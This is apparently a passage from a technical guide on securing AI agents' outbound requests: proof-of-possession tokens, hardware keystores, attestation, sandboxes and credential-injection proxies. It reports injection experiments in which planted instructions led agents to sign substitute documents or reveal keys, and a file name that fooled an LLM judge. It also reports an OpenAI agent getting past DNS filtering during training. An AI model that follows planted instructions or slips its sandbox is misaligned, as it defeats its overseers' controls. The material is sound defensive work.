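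A DPoP proof covers the method and the address, but not the query (the part of an address after a question mark), the other headers or the body. Fett and colleagues left these out because intermediaries may rewrite web requests in harmless ways, and signing more of the request would require both sides to undo those changes identically. They rely on TLS to protect the rest in transit. The gap matters more for an egress gateway than for a login, because an agent would put data in the query or the body. If a faulty program between the agent and the gateway replaced the comment, the proof would still be valid. The standard allows extra fields, so a company could add a digest of the body.

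There are two other obstacles to using DPoP at a gateway. The standard forbids using the DPoP authentication scheme in the header fields that clients use to log in to a proxy, so an egress gateway that uses DPoP's proof format needs its own header. Also, a server that doesn't support DPoP will probably ignore the key hash and accept the token as a bearer token, so a stolen token may still work at any gateway the company hasn't upgraded.

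### Proving the key when the connection opens

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, RFC 8705) puts the proof in the TLS connection instead. In ordinary TLS only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client also presents one and proves during the opening handshake that it has the matching private key. The token contains a hash of the client's certificate. The gateway gets the certificate from its TLS software, hashes it, and refuses the request if the two hashes differ.

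With this method, the agent's side signs once per connection. TLS then protects everything sent over the connection from outsiders, including the query and the body, but individual requests are not signed. If a hidden instruction reaches the agent while the connection is open, the agent can send its next request without using the key again.

The handshake happens before the gateway sees any token, so the gateway must be set up in advance to request a certificate. The client can create and sign its own certificate, so the company doesn't need to run a certificate authority for its agents.

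TLS protects each connection separately. If the agent's connection ends at a local proxy, which opens another to the gateway, the gateway receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. A token tied to the agent's certificate then fails, while one tied to the proxy's certificate works for every program the proxy serves.

### Choosing what to sign

A signature on the message itself can pass through a proxy. Backman, Richer and Sporny, in *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421), let the signer choose which parts of a request to cover. Both sides write those parts out in a fixed form, called the signature base. For the comment, it could look like this, with long values shortened and "egress-token" as an invented name for the header that carries the token:

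```
"@method": POST
"@target-uri": https://tickets.example/cases/812/comments
"content-digest": sha-256=:7c..09:
"egress-token": c812-01..a4..5d
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@target-uri" "content-digest"
    "egress-token");created=1791381840;keyid="3b..e1"
```

The agent's side signs these lines and sends the signature in a separate header. The gateway rebuilds the lines from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key named in the token.

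The list does not include the body, and the standard has no way to sign it directly. The signer instead hashes the body, puts the hash in the Content-Digest header, and signs that header. *Digest Fields* (Polli and Pardue, 2024) defines the header. The gateway must also hash the body it received and compare that hash with the one in the header. If it checks only the signature, someone can change the comment and leave the old digest in place.

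Freedom to choose what a signature covers is risky, because a signature that covers only the method POST is valid for every POST request, wherever it goes. Backman and colleagues therefore require each application to state which parts a signature must cover, and an egress gateway should refuse a signature that omits the full address, the body digest or the token. Strict coverage can also make the gateway reject a legitimate request, because the digest no longer matches if a proxy on the way reformats the JSON in the comment.

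| | DPoP | Certificate-bound token | HTTP Message Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the holder signs | Every request | Once, as the connection opens | Every request |
| Method and path | Signed | Protected in transit | Signed if listed |
| Query | Not signed | Protected in transit | Signed if listed |
| Body | Not signed | Protected in transit | Signed through its digest, if listed |
| Survives a proxy that ends TLS | Yes | No | Yes, if the proxy leaves the signed parts alone |

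With any of these methods, the gateway can check the key without calling the issuer, as long as the token identifies the key. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC) Sovereignty-Aware Systems by Design* (Fenoglio and Treleaven, 2026) describes the same use of capability tokens with proof of possession between organisations that let each other run computations on their data. Each organisation checks the signed permission at its own border, without a shared policy server.

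### Keys that stay inside a device

If the private key is in a file next to the token, a thief can copy both, and the proof adds little protection. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) finds that most agents' keys are in files, environment variables or a container's memory, where any tool the agent calls may be able to read them. Password vaults hide the key until someone needs it, but then place it in ordinary memory.

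A hardware keystore creates the key inside a device and signs with it there. A program sends the data and a *handle*, a reference that contains no part of the key, and gets back only the signature. The device may be a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in a computer, or a hardware security module (HSM), a dedicated unit that often serves many machines. Some devices also accept keys created elsewhere, but copies of an imported key may remain outside the device.

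An enclave is a protected area of a computer where a whole program can run without the operating system being able to read its memory. A key created there can stay there, together with the code that decides when to use it. That code could be written to sign only POST requests to /cases/812/comments, whereas a TPM used as a simple keystore signs whatever an authorised program sends it.

With any such storage, Fett and colleagues write, an attacker who runs code inside a client cannot take the key but can have the client sign new proofs for as long as it is online. The attacker can also prepare proofs for later, because the client writes the time into each one. In their example, a bank employee creates proofs dated in the future on a bank computer, copies them to another machine that never has the key, and uses them there, outside the bank's audit controls.

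The gateway can prevent proofs from being signed in advance by requiring each one to include an unpredictable nonce that the gateway supplies. The token hash also helps, because it makes a proof useless once its token expires. Stored proofs for a five-minute token therefore work for five minutes at most.

### Three keys for one comment

The path of one comment involves three keys or credentials, and each belongs in a different place.

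| Key | Where it belongs | What it does | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer's key | With the policy authority | Signs tokens | Create tokens for any destination |
| Holder's key | On the agent's machine, outside the model's context | Signs the agent's requests to the gateway | Use any live token tied to it |
| Destination key or password | At the proxy that performs credential injection | Identifies company-support to tickets.example | Post as company-support from anywhere, without a token |

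The issuer's key needs the strongest protection, because if it is stolen, no permission can be trusted. It is also the easiest of the three to isolate, since no agent needs to use it. Moving the holder's key into a TPM does not protect a ticket-system password that is still stored in a file in the agent's working folder.

Companies also have to keep the keys separate. Sambrook and Sovio warn about a device that developers can reach through either the checked tool for agents or the ordinary command line. If both routes use the same key, an agent that can run shell commands can get signatures through the command line without any checks. Each route therefore needs its own key. Likewise, if tickets.example accepted the holder's key as a login, an agent that found another way onto the network could bypass the gateway.

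### What attestation adds

A valid signature shows that someone used the key, but not whether the key is in hardware or which program asked for the signature. Attestation can supply both facts. The hardware takes a *measurement*, which is a hash of the program it has loaded, and signs a document containing it. This signing key is separate from the three above, and the hardware's maker or the cloud provider vouches for it. The gateway then compares the measurement with those of the programs the company has approved.

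An attestation on its own can be stale or belong to another request. A gateway might issue one nonce for the attestation and another for the request, and check them separately. A compromised machine could then hold back a signed request whose nonce is still valid, obtain a fresh attestation from a clean copy of the approved program, and send the two together. Both checks would pass, even though the approved program never handled that request.

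Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, faced this problem in a system where one agent proves to another that a private number obeys a rule, for instance that a client's order is below a limit, without revealing the number. The proof shows that some hidden number is below the limit. It doesn't show that an approved program read that number from the company's records. His solution is to use one nonce for both the attestation and the proof, and to tie each to the other. The same idea works for the comment:

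1. The gateway issues a nonce N.
2. The approved program computes D = SHA-256(N ‖ method ‖ address ‖ body digest), where ‖ joins the values in an unambiguous format, and asks the hardware for an attestation that includes D.
3. The program signs the request together with N and a hash of the attestation document.
4. The gateway checks that N is the value it issued and is still valid, recomputes D from the request, and checks the measurement and both signatures.

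D ties the attestation to this comment, and the hash in the third step ties the request to this attestation. The shared nonce, N, gives both the same age. The nonce alone would not be enough, because an attacker could get an attestation for N from the approved program and sign a different comment with the same N.

Gopalakrishna tested his version with a mock attestation authority whose root secret anyone can derive. The tests show that the checks accept matching pairs and reject mismatched ones, but not whether the scheme would withstand an attack on real hardware. They also revealed that in an early version, every proof failed if no measurement had been registered, because the proving side always included an attestation and the gateway expected one only when there was a registered measurement. A company that adopts the scheme has to switch both sides over together and register a new measurement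 whenever it rebuilds the approved program.

Even with real hardware, attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that its input is true. Gopalakrishna gives the example of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no disk or network of their own and receive everything through the host computer. To stop the host from altering the input, the enclave itself must be the endpoint of the encrypted connection to the data source. The program must also contain the information it uses to recognise that source, so that any change to that information changes the measurement. These measures can't protect the wording of the ticket comment, because an intact, approved program may still receive its text from an agent that has followed a planted instruction.

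### Testing agents with a hardware keystore

Sambrook and Sovio, who work on hardware security at Huawei, tested how easily a planted instruction can make an agent misuse a key it cannot copy. Their agent reads files and calls a tool that signs documents. Between the tool and the keystore they put a program that makes several checks:

- **Session.** Only a registered agent can open a session. In the tests each session lasted 300 seconds and allowed 15 signatures. It also stored the user's instruction word for word, and the agent could not change it.
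- **Commitment.** If the operator knows the document in advance, the operator stores its SHA-256 digest before the agent reads anything. The program refuses to sign any other document, and the agent has no tool for changing the digest.
- **Outside content.** Once the agent has fetched a web page, a person must approve further signatures.
- **Judge.** A second language model compares the user's instruction with the requested action. It sees the tool, the key's handle, the file name, the size and the start of the digest, but not the document or the agent's explanation. It can approve the request, block it or pass it to a person.
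- **No commitment.** If the operator stored no digest, a person must approve the signature even when the judge has no objection.

The main test combined three user tasks with four attack goals. Sambrook and Sovio ran each combination four times on each of three models, which gave 144 trials with the checks and 144 without. They took the wording of the injected messages from AgentDojo. They told the models to follow all instructions so that the models' caution would not hide the effect of the checks. In every trial with the checks on, the operator had stored a digest.

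The evaluation used two baselines. The first kept the keystore but turned off the checks, to test whether hardware alone prevents misuse. The second, for key theft, replaced the keystore with an ordinary file server that held the private key in a file.

| Attack | Baseline | Trials | Succeeded in baseline | Succeeded with full protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a substitute document | Keystore, no checks | 72 | 16 (22.2%) | 0 |
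| Sign another document before the task | Keystore, no checks | 36 | 2 (5.6%) | 0 |
| Read out the private key | Key in a file | 36 | 8 (22.2%) | 0 |
| All | Both | 144 | 26 (18.1%) | 0 |

The overall figure of 18.1% combines two different situations. The substitution result is more useful here because the attack succeeded in 22.2% of trials even though the key was in the keystore. Nobody extracted the key, but the keystore signed the wrong document when the agent asked it to. Keeping a key in hardware stops someone from copying it but doesn't stop an agent from using it for the wrong request, so the keystore is another confused deputy.

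Qwen2.5-72B signed the substitute in 11 of 24 trials and never revealed the key, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash signed it once in 24 trials and revealed the key in 6 of 12. A fourth model followed the injection only once in 48 trials, so Sambrook and Sovio left it out of the totals.

The researchers ran the attacks on SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware keystore, and used a real TPM only to test compatibility and speed. The checks run before a request reaches the device, so a real chip would probably give the same results for substitution. The researchers excluded physical attacks from the study, so the trials don't show how well a chip would resist them.

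### How a file name defeated the judge

In further tests, Sambrook and Sovio hid the malicious instruction in a tool's description, as a compromised tool server could. They turned off the commitment and human approval to test the judge alone. The user asked for a signature on contract.txt, and the attack redirected the agent to another file.

When the other file had an unrelated, harmless-looking name, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials without the judge and in none of 60 with it. When the researchers named the file to look like a later, approved version of the contract, the judge blocked none of 60 attempts. With the judge on, 80.0% of attacks succeeded on one model and 66.7% on the other, compared with 76.7% and 73.3% without it, differences that chance can explain.

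The judge never saw the agent's prose, which protected it from direct persuasion. But the agent supplied the file name, which an attacker could influence through the agent. A judge at an egress gateway would face the same problem with any field the agent fills in, such as a message's subject line. The judge also needs something to compare the request with. When the user's instruction named no document, attacks succeeded in 66.7% of trials with the judge and 63.3% without it.

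With mandatory human approval back on, the success rate was zero again. The judge had approved all 264 signing calls in these trials, so all the protection came from the approval step. No person took part in that step. Requests timed out, which counted as refusal, and in the harmless task that needed approval, the test software approved automatically. The study therefore did not test whether a person could tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

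### What zero successes in 144 trials means

A system can have a real failure rate and still pass a test without a failure. If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 144 this is about 0.24, so a defence that fails once in a hundred attacks would pass such a test about a quarter of the time.

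Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. Sambrook and Sovio use the Wilson interval. With no successes, its lower end is zero and its upper end is

1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

| Trials without a success | Upper end of the interval |
|---|---|
| 9 | 29.9% |
| 26 | 12.9% |
| 144 | 2.6% |
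| 600 | 0.6% |

Zero successes in 144 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6% for attacks like the ones tested. The upper limit is almost 30% for Suresh and Gao's nine rejected delegation attacks and 0.6% for Prakash's 600 rejected misuses of tokens.

The 2.6% may understate how often the checks could fail. An injection that the model ignores never reaches them, and without protection only 26 of the 144 attacks worked. If about the same number reached the checks in the protected system, the upper end would rise from 2.6% to 12.9%. The trials were also not fully independent, since they repeated 12 scenarios with the models set to vary their answers as little as possible.

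The logic of the commitment check is stronger evidence than the number of trials, because a program that correctly compares SHA-256 digests will reject every substitute. The trials show that the researchers' code performed the comparison where it should. The key-theft result likewise follows from the design, since the protected system had no key file to read.

A confidence interval applies only to the kinds of attack that were tested, and the study's results varied widely with the choice of attack. Sambrook and Sovio adapted 32 templates from MCPTox, a public collection of poisoned tool descriptions, to their signing tools, and at most 9.4% of these attacks succeeded on any model without protection. Three attacks they wrote specifically for the signing tools succeeded in nine of nine trials on one of the same models. The judge also had a perfect record, with no successful attacks in 60 trials,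 until the researchers changed the file name.

### From signed documents to outbound requests

The study counted signatures on the wrong documents and did not test whether an agent could send data to the wrong destination, so its percentages don't predict how often an agent would leak data through a gateway. But it also found that a valid session and a working key produce a signature for whatever the agent requests, and this applies here because the holder's key works the same way.

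A signed contract can do harm as soon as someone trusts the signature, but the holder's signature on a web request has no effect until the gateway accepts it. Misuse of the key is therefore limited to what the agent's live tokens allow. For example, if an agent working on case 812 is misled into signing a request to post on case 813, the gateway will refuse the request because the token is for a different path.

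Having the operator commit a digest of the content before the agent reads anything closes most of the remaining gap, and the check takes less than a millisecond. But the operator has to know the exact content in advance. Sambrook and Sovio contrast an agent that commits an already approved patch with one that must first find the bug and write the fix. A comment on case 812 is usually of the second kind, because the agent has to read the case before it can explain a fix, and any planted instruction would be in the case.

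The company can still commit to the parts it knows, as it does with the case, method and account in its token. Sambrook and Sovio similarly suggest that an operator could commit to a payment's amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice.

The program stores one digest at a time, and each new one replaces the last. If it accepted a list of approved documents, an attacker could swap one for another at the wrong moment. An agent that sends fifty prepared messages therefore needs fifty separate commitments.

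Quotas are easy to enforce without inspecting the content, but they limit only the amount of damage. An agent with 15 signatures per session can still sign 15 wrong documents. A quota of one is safer, but an agent whose connection fails halfway may have to ask for a new permission.

Human approval works when nobody knows the content in advance, but it takes the most human effort of any option. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype does not limit how many approval requests it sends to a person, so it could cause the inattention that NVIDIA warns about. An agent that answers customers reads strangers' text all day, so a rule requiring approval after any outside content would apply to every comment.

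Another gap is that the prototype marks a session that contains outside content but not the files written during it. Text from the web could lose its mark if the agent saved it and read it back later. The researchers avoid this by giving the agent no tool for writing files. A coding agent needs one, so the company would have to attach the mark to each file and check it whenever the agent reads that file.

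Speed matters as well, especially with short-lived tokens. Sambrook and Sovio measured these times for a single signature, without the time the agent's own model needs:

| | SoftHSM | TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks and signature | about 10 ms | about 350 ms |
| With the language-model judge | about 1,069 ms | about 1,409 ms |

Most of the difference between the columns comes from the chip's signing time of 341 milliseconds. The gap widened under load. With 20 agents sharing one keystore and no judge, the average time was 168 milliseconds on SoftHSM and 31 seconds on the TPM. On the TPM, 67 of 100 signing calls failed, all because the session had expired or used up its quota before the chip got through its queue. With the judge on and SoftHSM as the keystore, 20 agents waited almost 24 seconds on average because a single copy of the judge handled every call in turn.

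A company with many agents would therefore need several devices, a faster HSM or longer token lifetimes. Certificate-bound tokens would reduce the load because the key signs once per connection, but the gateway would then have no signature on individual requests. Companies can also leave out the judge. Sambrook and Sovio say that their guarantees hold without it, and that it spares people some approval requests when the attacker has not thought about the file name.

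## Making the proxy the only way out for a known process

The gateway's checks work only if every request has to pass through the proxy and the proxy knows which program is calling.

### Why a proxy setting is not a barrier

Most command-line tools look for a proxy's address in *environment variables*, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. If HTTPS_PROXY contains an address, tools such as curl and git send their encrypted web requests there. This works only if the program follows the setting, and Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, warns that some programs connect directly. For example, the fetch function in Node.js, which runs JavaScript, ignores these variables by default. Traffic can therefore bypass the proxy without any attack, and a malicious program can ignore the setting deliberately.

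Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a design that relies on such variables for agents running in a Docker *container*, a group of processes with its own view of the files and the network. As a partial safeguard, the design replaces the list of certificate issuers that Python and curl trust, so those tools reject a real site's certificate if they connect directly. Node.js instead adds the proxy's issuer to its usual list, so a direct connection can still succeed. An extra setting narrows this gap, but a program can supply its own list. Nous Research advises against using a sandbox that depends on this proxy to run untrusted Node.js code that opens its own connections.

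Anthropic lists two ways to proxy traffic from programs that ignore the proxy environment variables. The tool proxychains intercepts a program's calls to the standard networking functions, but a program can bypass it by calling the operating system's kernel directly. Firewall rules can instead redirect outbound connections to a transparent proxy, which works even if the program has no proxy support. These rules are a real barrier if they cover every protocol and the agent cannot change them.

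### Removing the other routes

Linux can place a group of processes in a *network namespace*, which has its own network interfaces and routes. A new namespace has only a loopback interface, which lets the programs inside it reach each other but gives their packets no route out.

The company then adds one exit, usually a *Unix domain socket*, which appears as a file and lets programs on the same machine communicate. The proxy listens on the socket from outside the container, and the company makes the file visible inside it.

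A virtual machine can work the same way. Anthropic describes a setup with Firecracker, software for running small virtual machines, in which the agent's machine has no external network interface. The machine reaches the proxy on the host through vsock, a direct channel between a virtual machine and its host.

These barriers differ in strength. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, but its security still depends on the software that runs it. Firecracker can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, which makes a separate one for each task practical.

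The company can add another barrier around the machine. In a cloud, it can run the containers on a private network with no internet gateway, where firewall rules block all outbound traffic except to the proxy. Even if a program escapes its container, it cannot reach an outside site directly.

### One connection in Anthropic's sandbox runtime

Anthropic publishes its sandbox runtime as an open-source package, and Claude Code uses it to run shell commands. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* and Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* describe its parts. Suppose the coding agent uses curl on Linux to post its comment to tickets.example:

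1. A tool called bubblewrap starts curl in a network namespace with no route out.
2. The proxy variables direct curl to a port inside the namespace, where a relay program called socat is listening.
3. The relay passes the data through a Unix socket to a proxy outside the sandbox.
4. The proxy compares the requested host name with the list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, and Claude Code asks the user about each new domain unless an administrator has set it to refuse.
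5. If the domain is allowed, the proxy connects to tickets.example and relays the encrypted traffic.

The environment variables now only help programs find the proxy. If a program ignores them, its connection fails. On macOS, the runtime uses Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox framework, to get the same effect.

The built-in proxy doesn't decrypt the connection, so it can't read the case number. To check a token for case 812, the company would have to connect its own proxy, which the runtime allows.

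In Claude Code, this sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Anthropic notes that the list of allowed domains does not limit WebFetch, the agent's tool for reading web pages. Tool servers on the same machine and scripts that Claude Code runs automatically are also outside the sandbox. A company that wants all of this traffic to leave through one exit has to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime.

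Claude Code can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Depending on the permission mode, the retry may need approval from the user or a second model, or it may run without approval. An administrator can turn these retries off.

### One connection through Cloudflare's outbound Workers

The infrastructure company Cloudflare runs sandboxes for its customers' agents. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) introduces outbound Workers, which are small programs that handle the web requests leaving a sandbox. The customer writes the Worker, and Cloudflare runs it outside the sandbox on the same machine. The same comment would travel like this:

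1. curl opens an ordinary HTTPS connection to tickets.example, with no proxy setting.
2. The platform diverts the connection to a network process outside the sandbox. This process reads the host name from the start of the TLS handshake and presents a certificate for that name.
3. curl accepts the certificate because the sandbox trusts a certificate authority that Cloudflare created for this sandbox alone. The authority's private key stays in the network process.
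4. The network process passes the decrypted request to the Worker, along with the sandbox's identifier.
5. The Worker refuses the request or sends it on, and can log it or add a credential first.

Because the Worker can read the method and the path, the company can write a rule that permits only a POST to /cases/812/comments. The company must also trust the proxy more, because the proxy can now read everything the agent sends over HTTPS.

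If each sandbox has its own certificate authority, someone who steals one authority's key cannot use it to impersonate websites to other sandboxes. Nous Research's proxy uses one authority, valid for ten years, for all the sandboxes on a host. If someone steals its key and can redirect the sandboxes' traffic, the proxy's protection fails for all of them.

The rules can also change while the sandbox runs. In Cloudflare's example, a sandbox can reach GitHub and the npm package registry while it installs software. The platform then blocks all web requests before the agent starts work. The new rule also applies to new requests on connections already open.

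### How the proxy identifies the caller

A proxy can't rely on a name that the program writes into its own request. It needs information from the operating system.

On a Unix socket, the proxy can ask the kernel for the *peer credentials*, the process number, user and group of the process that opened the connection. The caller cannot simply invent them. However, the kernel can reuse a process number for a new program after the old one exits. Nous Research's software guards against this when shutting down its own proxy by giving the proxy a random value at startup and checking for that value before it stops the process with the recorded number.

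A process can also pass an open connection to another program, and the peer credentials still identify the original process. Relays cause a similar problem. In Anthropic's runtime on Linux, socat connects to the Unix socket, so peer credentials there would identify socat, not curl.

*Kernel-level tagging* also works for ordinary network connections. Linux sorts processes into control groups, and a new process starts in its parent's group. The kernel can tag each connection with the control group of the process that opened it, and a firewall rule can let only the ticket helper's group reach the proxy. An unprivileged program cannot change its group. But the tag stays on the machine, so a gateway on another machine doesn't receive it.

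*Workload identity* gives a program an identity that other machines can check. The open standard SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) defines names such as spiffe://company.example/ticket-helper and the signed documents that carry them. SPIRE, a common implementation, runs a program on each machine that hands out these documents. When the helper requests one over a local socket, SPIRE identifies the calling process from kernel information. It can then compare the process with the company's registered entries, using details such as its user account, the hash of its program file or its container image. If they match, the helper receives a short-lived certificate and its private key, which it can use for mutual TLS with the gateway.

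Cloudflare notes that many outside services do not accept workload identity tokens, so a platform may have to build its own system for exchanging them. A company can still use SPIFFE between its agents and its own gateway, and let the gateway hold the outside service's password.

### Binding to a process or to a whole sandbox

Cloudflare's Worker receives the identifier of the sandbox, not of the program making the request. If the agent installs a package with a malicious script and that script posts to tickets.example, the Worker treats the request like one from the ticket helper and adds the company's credential.

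Nous Research's design has the same limit. It puts a proxy token in the container's environment, under the name that software normally uses for the real key, so existing programs work unchanged. Every program that inherits the environment can read and use the token. Someone who steals the token can't use it from another network, because the proxy does not listen there. On Linux, however, other containers on Docker's default network can reach the proxy, so a token leaked to one of them would work from there too.

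| | Bound to a process | Bound to a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the permission | One process, with all the code it loads | Every program in the sandbox |
| How the proxy recognises the caller | Information from the kernel or a workload identity | A separate channel, identifier or token for each sandbox |
| What can go wrong | A relay or a script interpreter hides the real caller | A malicious package uses the shared permission |

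Process binding would stop the package's script if it runs as a separate process and the proxy accepts only the helper, but it would not stop a malicious library inside the helper. It also fails if the proxy identifies the helper only as "Python", because every Python script on the machine then matches. Programs under the same user account may be able to read each other's memory, so the helper should have its own account.

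The company can also give the helper its own sandbox. The agent's sandbox then has no token and can only pass text to the helper, whose sandbox can post to case 812. Since only the helper runs in that second sandbox, identifying the sandbox is almost as precise as identifying the process.

### Adding the credential at the proxy

In the simplest form of credential injection, the agent sends its request with no credential and the proxy adds one. Nous Research's proxy instead replaces a proxy token in the request with the real key.

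To do either with an encrypted request, the proxy has to decrypt it by terminating the TLS connection, as Cloudflare's network process does. The company can avoid this by giving the agent a tool that runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic's example is a tool that accepts git commands from the agent and passes them to a proxy on the host, which logs in to the code repository.

Injection also makes it easier to replace a credential. According to Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes*, new requests use a changed secret immediately, without any update to the sandbox. The operator of Nous Research's proxy has to restart it to load a new key.

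A proxy that only replaces text in a header cannot handle some credentials. Amazon's cloud services require a signature computed over the request, and some of Google's require the program to obtain a temporary token from a key file. Nous Research warns that keys for these services stay in the sandbox if the user provides them. A proxy could compute the signature itself, but it would need code for each signing scheme.

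Like a hardware keystore, credential injection prevents theft of the credential but not its misuse. If the proxy adds the company-support password to every request for tickets.example, an agent that has read a planted instruction can post to any case. To prevent this, the proxy has to check for a permission that covers the specific request before adding the password.

### CapSeal's request cycle

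Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, combine injection with such a check. Their prototype puts a trusted program, the broker, between the agent and its credentials. A request has six stages:

1. **Registration.** The agent's side connects to the broker over a Unix socket. The broker reads the peer credentials and opens a session.
2. **Capability request.** The agent names an action, the label of a credential and the limits it wants, such as POST to one path at tickets.example with a stated message format.
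3. **Policy.** The broker grants the request, refuses it or requires further approval.
4. **Invocation.** The agent submits the comment with a *handle*, here a reference to the permission. It adds a sequence number, a nonce and a timestamp so that the broker can recognise a copied request.
5. **Execution.** The broker checks the session, expiry, remaining uses and limits. It then adds the credential and sends the request itself.
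6. **Audit.** The broker records the action in a log whose entries are cryptographically linked, so that later changes are detectable.

The handle works only in the session for which the broker issued it, so another process with its own session can't use a copy from a log. But in the prototype, an adapter translates the agent's tool calls and communicates with the broker over the socket. If several agents shared one adapter, the broker could not distinguish them by peer credentials alone.

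For web requests, the broker refuses any login header that the agent supplies. This stops an agent from sending data to its permitted host under an attacker's account. The broker also removes credentials from the response, in case the service repeats them.

For SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines, the broker executes the command itself. Jin and colleagues reject a common alternative, which lets a program use an SSH key through a local socket without seeing the key, because an agent with access to the socket could use the key for other commands. Their broker checks the user, the command and the remote machine's key, so it refuses a different machine that answers to the same name.

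### What the CapSeal tests measured

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines, B1 and B2, in which the agent had direct access to the secrets. For both HTTP and SSH, they ran a harmless task, a prompt for the secret, and a prompt for an action outside the permitted limits.

| Share of trials | B1 | B2 | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key leaked, HTTP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Key leaked, SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
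| Unauthorised use, HTTP and SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Harmless task completed, HTTP and SSH | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The HTTP leakage result is clear and follows from the design, because an agent can print a key only if it has received it. The tests used fixed prompts and scripted programs to drive the attacks, so a leakage rate of 1.000 does not mean that real agents always reveal their keys.

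The study can't show whether the defence prevents unauthorised use or SSH key leakage, because no attempt at either succeeded, even in the baselines. For unauthorised use, the 95% confidence interval is 0 to 3.7% for all three systems, which corresponds to 100 trials under the Wilson formula.

This leaves CapSeal's limits on destination and command largely untested, although they are the part most relevant to egress. A better test would use attacks that succeed against an agent with the raw key, such as sending a permitted kind of request to the wrong case.

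The broker added little delay. The researchers timed 500 requests for each system and protocol, using servers on the same machine:

| System | Median, HTTP | Median, SSH |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.160 ms | 7.470 ms |
| CapSeal | 0.309 ms | 7.678 ms |
| CaMeL-style checks | 0.392 ms | 7.795 ms |
| ClawKeeper-style checks | 0.896 ms | 8.421 ms |

CapSeal nearly doubled the HTTP time, but the difference is 0.149 milliseconds, far less than a typical internet delay. The last two rows are for the researchers' reconstructions of other published defences, without those systems' language models, so they don't show how fast the originals are. The SSH figures exclude the time to set up the connection.

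CapSeal also depends on the machine's operating system. An attacker with administrator rights can read the broker's memory or replace the program, a case Jin and colleagues exclude. Because the broker both grants and enforces permissions, an attacker who takes it over defeats both steps. The broker also does not close other network routes by itself.

### Name lookups outside the proxy

A sandbox may block connections but still let programs send DNS queries, which are also outbound traffic. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's account, reported that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run got past DNS filtering and queried an outside chatbot.

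The fix is to give the sandbox no DNS server. The agent gives the proxy a host name, and the proxy looks it up only after checking that the name is allowed. In Anthropic's setup for a container without a network, lookups inside the container fail. If a program in the sandbox needs DNS, it can use a server that answers only for approved names and does not forward other queries.

### Local sockets and metadata services

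A network namespace does not block Unix sockets that appear as files, so a sandboxed program can still connect to any it can open. Some lead to powerful services. For example, Anthropic warns that access to Docker's control socket effectively gives a program access to the host. On Linux, Anthropic's runtime needs an optional filter to block Unix sockets, so a company has to check that the filter is installed.

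The fix is to expose only the proxy's socket. GitLab, a software development platform, has a setting that lets its agents use all Unix sockets on the host. The setting is off by default, and GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* recommends it only when necessary and in trusted environments. GitLab always allows the hostname that containers use for their host machine, so a service on that machine may be reachable without any Unix socket.

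Cloud providers run a *metadata service* that a virtual machine can reach at a fixed local address. The service describes the machine and can issue temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. The proxy has to refuse requests to this address even when the sandbox's direct connections are blocked, because the proxy may run on the same machine and could otherwise forward those requests.

Nous Research's proxy refuses metadata and private network addresses by default, even if their host names are on the allowlist. It checks the IP address when it connects, because the owner of an allowed name could change its DNS record to point to an address inside the company. The check also covers the alternative IPv6 forms of these addresses.

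### Child processes and inherited access

When a program starts another, the child normally receives a copy of the parent's environment variables and may receive its open files and connections. In Anthropic's sandbox, child processes inherit the restrictions, as intended, but by default they also inherit any credentials in the environment. Anthropic has a setting that removes its own and cloud providers' credentials, and GitLab passes only the variables that the agent and git need. A launcher should build a new environment for each child from a short list of variables and close every connection the child doesn't need.

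A program outside the sandbox can also act on files written inside it. If the company exempts a Docker tool because the tool cannot run in the sandbox, the agent can write the tool's configuration file and then run the tool with the user's full access. Anthropic warns about this case and advises keeping the list of exempt commands narrow. Where possible, the company should keep a tool in the sandbox and allow access to the one directory or host it needs.

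### When the sandbox does not start

GitLab runs agent jobs, called flows, on machines called runners, and isolates them with Anthropic's runtime. If the runtime is missing or lacks the privileges to create a sandbox, GitLab runs the flow anyway by default. It logs a warning, but the network rules do not apply, so the flow can reach any destination that the runner can. The warning might go unread until after data has left.

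GitLab later added a setting that makes the job fail instead. An administrator or the owner of a top-level group can turn it on, and individual projects cannot turn it off. But the setting only checks for the runtime's command, srt, in the job. A project that supplies its own container image or setup script controls which program has that name, so GitLab says the setting cannot guarantee isolation there. It also recommends restricting outbound traffic on the runner's side, for instance with a firewall on the host, which still works if the sandbox never starts.

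Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox by default if the sandbox can't start, but administrators can make it exit instead. Nous Research's software is stricter by default and won't create a Docker sandbox when the proxy is enabled but not running.

A sandbox can also start without enforcing its network restrictions. GitLab's security advisory *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in which the runtime failed to enforce these restrictions properly when the policy listed no allowed domains. The policy that should have been strictest could therefore leave the network open. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16.

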